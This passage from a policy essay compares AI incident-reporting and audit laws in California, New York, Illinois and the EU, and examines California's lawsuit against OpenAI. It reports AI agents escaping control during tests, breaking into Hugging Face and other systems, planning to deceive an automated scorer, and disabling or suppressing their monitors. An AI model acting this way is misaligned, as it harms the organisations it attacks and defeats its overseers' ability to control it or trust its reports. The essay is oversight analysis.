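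A public investigator would need a rule for when to investigate. Aviation rules define accidents by injuries and damage, but they also cover near misses. ICAO says a serious incident differs from an accident "only in the result". By that standard, the investigator should be able to examine an AI agent that obtained the passwords to a hospital's computers but did nothing with them. An investigator that had to wait for harm would miss some of the best opportunities to learn.

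Countries would also have to agree on who investigates. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a French hospital's computers. Under rules like aviation's, France would normally lead the investigation because the incident happened there, and the United States would have to supply relevant information on request. But most of the evidence would be on the company's servers in America. A French investigator with custody of the hospital's computers might be able to tell exactly what the agents did but have almost no evidence of why they did it.

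Staff may speak more freely, and a developer might share more of its reasoning about what went wrong, if investigators protect their statements and aim only to prevent another incident. But victims may want compensation, and prosecutors may want evidence. Aviation handles this by keeping investigations separate from legal proceedings, without granting companies immunity. An AI investigator could do the same, although the same logs would probably be important to both the investigation and the legal proceedings.

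An investigator could not examine every incident, so it would have to choose. If developers reported only the incidents they considered serious, they would be making part of that choice themselves. It would be better for them to send a short entry on every incident, with a fingerprint of the underlying log, and let the investigator decide which logs to open.

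## Laws on what developers must report and who may check it

The main AI laws require developers to write safety documents and report certain incidents. A few also let somebody check what developers write, but none creates a public investigator like the NTSB.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developers must review the framework every year and publish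 any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new frontier model. The report covers the results of the developer's risk assessments and how far outsiders took part. A system card with this information meets this requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 therefore made a voluntary document compulsory, but the developer still writes it.

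Large developers send the state's emergency office a summary of their risk assessments for models used internally, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that late amendments removed them from the public disclosure rules. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.

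Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An official with a subpoena could check whether a redaction was justified. But the rule doesn't cover the raw records behind the document, so a company could keep a redacted paragraph about an agent for five years and delete the agent's transcript after a month.

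Developers must report a critical safety incident to the emergency office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that stole a hospital's passwords and did nothing with them would probably not qualify. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

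The Hugging Face attack may not have met this definition. Nobody was hurt. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under the second rule, because the agents planned to deceive the automated scorer and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that fooling a scorer is different from escaping the company's control.

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances (DLA Piper, 2025). Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than the smallest developer classed as large earns in a day.

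The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give each person who reports through it monthly updates on their response. The rules do not protect an employee who tells METR instead, and they would not protect a contractor who had noticed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were not running on its feedback platforms.

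Fortune's *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law* (2026) reports an early complaint under the act. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act by failing to keep its own promises with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the act requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and communicate honestly about it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

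### New York and Illinois

California's governor called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two states have used it as one. New York's amended RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, has much the same framework and reporting duties as SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

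Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, becoming the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley sees this as part of a broader move from documents that developers write to independent verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

The audits start on 1 January 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The developer hires the auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, says in its summary that the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive them.

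A ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning shares in its client, but the auditor would still have an interest in being hired again the next year, and a developer could still look for the most forgiving firm. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the act also sets rules for access and record-keeping, which will matter as much as the auditor's independence. An honest auditor who sees only documents that the developer picked is in much the same position as METR and Redwood on their first visit to OpenAI.

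The audit also checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. Suppose one company promises to monitor the written reasoning of every agent in its hacking tests, and another promises "appropriate" monitoring. Both then run a test with the monitors off, as OpenAI did in July. The auditor would fail the first company and might pass the second, although their agents were equally free to misbehave. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, unless customers or regulators notice the vaguer wording.

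Illinois requires developers to report incidents to the emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Only the attorney general enforces the act, so a developer must report its incidents to the official who may penalise it.

California's other two laws of 2026 concern those who check AI developers. AB 1405 began as a proposal to require AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would take complaints about their misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection from lawsuits for developers whose models passed. Such protection would strongly encourage developers to seek certification and, equally, to choose a lenient certifier.

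### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A signatory must send the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. It can take up to 15 more working days if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The AI Office receives the full text, except for redactions that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

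The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, along with any other transcripts that were important to the assessment. The random samples limit the developer's ability to choose which results to show. But five may be too few to reveal rare behaviour. The coding agent described earlier switched off its monitor in 12 of 400 runs, so five random transcripts would have only about a 14% chance of including at least one of those runs, while 100 would have a 97% chance. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and would need to do so to detect behaviour this rare.

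Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two main exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is for a developer that searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a developer could qualify for it by offering terms that good evaluators refuse. It must at least explain to the AI Office why no independent evaluator tested the model.

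A developer must file its first incident report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. As in the American laws, the period starts only when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly will have fewer deadlines to meet. A short deadline would have done little about the takeover of OpenAI's own package server, because the staff who saw the early signs didn't understand them.

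Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models, including against companies that did not sign the code. It can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

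These powers come closest to letting a public body test what a developer writes. But the act mainly covers models that a company has put on the market. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack might fall outside it, because OpenAI never meant to release that model.

### The rules side by side

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the weakest legal force of the arrangements described here. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. A company that publicly claims to follow it but doesn't could still be sued under ordinary consumer law.

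| Rule | Who writes the text | Who holds the evidence | Who may inspect it | What happens if the text misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | The developer, which keeps redacted material for five years | No routine inspector; the attorney general can use a subpoena | Up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was honest and reasonable |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | No compulsory outside auditor | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
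| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer; the auditor reports on compliance | The developer | From 2028, an auditor whom the developer hires | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, with outside evaluators' reports attached | The developer; the AI Office gets the full report and random samples | The Commission and experts it appoints | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading the Commission |
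| White House accord | The developer | The developer | An outside auditor | No penalty under the accord |

The developer holds the raw record in every row. The laws differ mainly in whether anyone else has a right to look at it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in the first state lawsuit over the agents' attacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta may have chosen these laws because they don't depend on anyone being injured or on a definition of catastrophic risk.

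The complaint alleges that OpenAI's safety statements were part of the offence. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing their safeguards and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. If a court agrees, wording in a safety document that seemed merely flattering could become evidence of deception. For example, OpenAI's August report still had a heading about running such tests "in a secure environment".

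The most widely repeated allegation is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. They might range from an agent ignoring an instruction to stay in one folder to an agent breaking into a government website.

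OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). In response, California points to the agent that got into the Australian government's health portal in June. That incident was serious, but the public doesn't have the facts about all 80 cases needed to judge whether it was as severe.

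Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office said it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times.

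If the state's account is right, the researchers OpenAI invited in August saw far more than an attorney general with a subpoena did in the autumn. But those researchers worked on terms OpenAI had agreed to, and they couldn't fine it. A company facing a possible lawsuit usually gives the other side as little as the law allows, even if it has nothing unusual to hide.

A court can force OpenAI to hand over more information during discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Myrow, thinks this could produce a fuller account of what happened, and that a judge could order better monitoring. Myrow adds that the public may learn little if the two sides settle before trial. Courts can seal trade secrets, so even a full trial might leave the public with a partial record.

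The records should at least still exist. In August, 15 other state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Their letter did not give anyone else a copy of the records, but OpenAI would find it very hard to explain any later deletion to a judge.

The fines could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement, or every person who read one. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which would probably worry the company more.

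OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it listed what it had done since July, including publishing detailed technical and independent reports. Other developers' agents also broke into real systems, which is relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless but not to whether its assurances were true. OpenAI's use of the independent reports shows that a voluntary outside review can also help a company defend itself, even one that excluded the company's handling of the incident. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

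### Does liability make developers write less?

The suit gives developers a reason to be less candid, because its best-known number came from OpenAI itself. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a November research report's finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that the company should count fewer incidents and publish less research. Meta's researchers describe a similar reaction at their company after the 2021 leak.

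A LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* applies this argument to the ban on misleading statements. If anything a company says about catastrophic risk could turn out to be misleading, its safest course is to avoid the subject. The argument is strongest for interviews, blog posts and voluntary research, because no law requires a company to produce them.

Developers have less incentive to withhold findings from documents that the law requires. A developer can't avoid liability under SB 53 by leaving its risk assessments out of a transparency report, because the omission would itself violate the act. It also can't easily pass off silence as a lack of evidence when everyone knows it had to do an assessment. In Dye's model, this is like raising the probability that a silent company holds evidence from 50% to nearly 100%, so the company can hide very little by staying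 silent.

Developers can still choose vague wording, such as "We monitored runs as appropriate", which gives readers almost no information and is very hard to challenge. "We monitored all 400 runs" is much more informative, but it could be proved false, so a ban on misleading statements could push a nervous company towards the vague version. Requiring particular facts, such as the number of runs and how many the company monitored, would prevent this better than a larger fine.

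The ban also punishes honest mistakes less than critics suggest. Anthropic later revised its first answer to METR about training pressure. If it had published that first answer, the good-faith exception would probably have covered it. The exception would not cover a confident claim that a company made without checking, if a reasonable company would have checked.

OpenAI's conduct in the autumn is some evidence against a strong chilling effect. In September, when state officials were already asking about the attack, it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The disclosure about disabled monitoring came after the subpoena. But outsiders can't count what OpenAI decided not to publish, and the lawsuit may change what it publishes next.

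The case for punishing misleading assurances is stronger than the case against it. Bonta's deception claim is mainly that OpenAI called its tests well controlled when they weren't, and a company that had described its tests accurately would be much harder to accuse. The danger is in using candid incident reports as evidence for penalties. Aviation rules restrict how statements to investigators can be used, but Illinois will send every critical incident report directly to its enforcer.

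A state could bar the use of developers' reports as evidence in penalty cases while leaving their public assurances open to challenge. Companies might then report an embarrassing incident just to make it unusable in court. To prevent that, the protection would have to cover only the report itself, so that a prosecutor could still demand the underlying logs and use them to prove the same facts.
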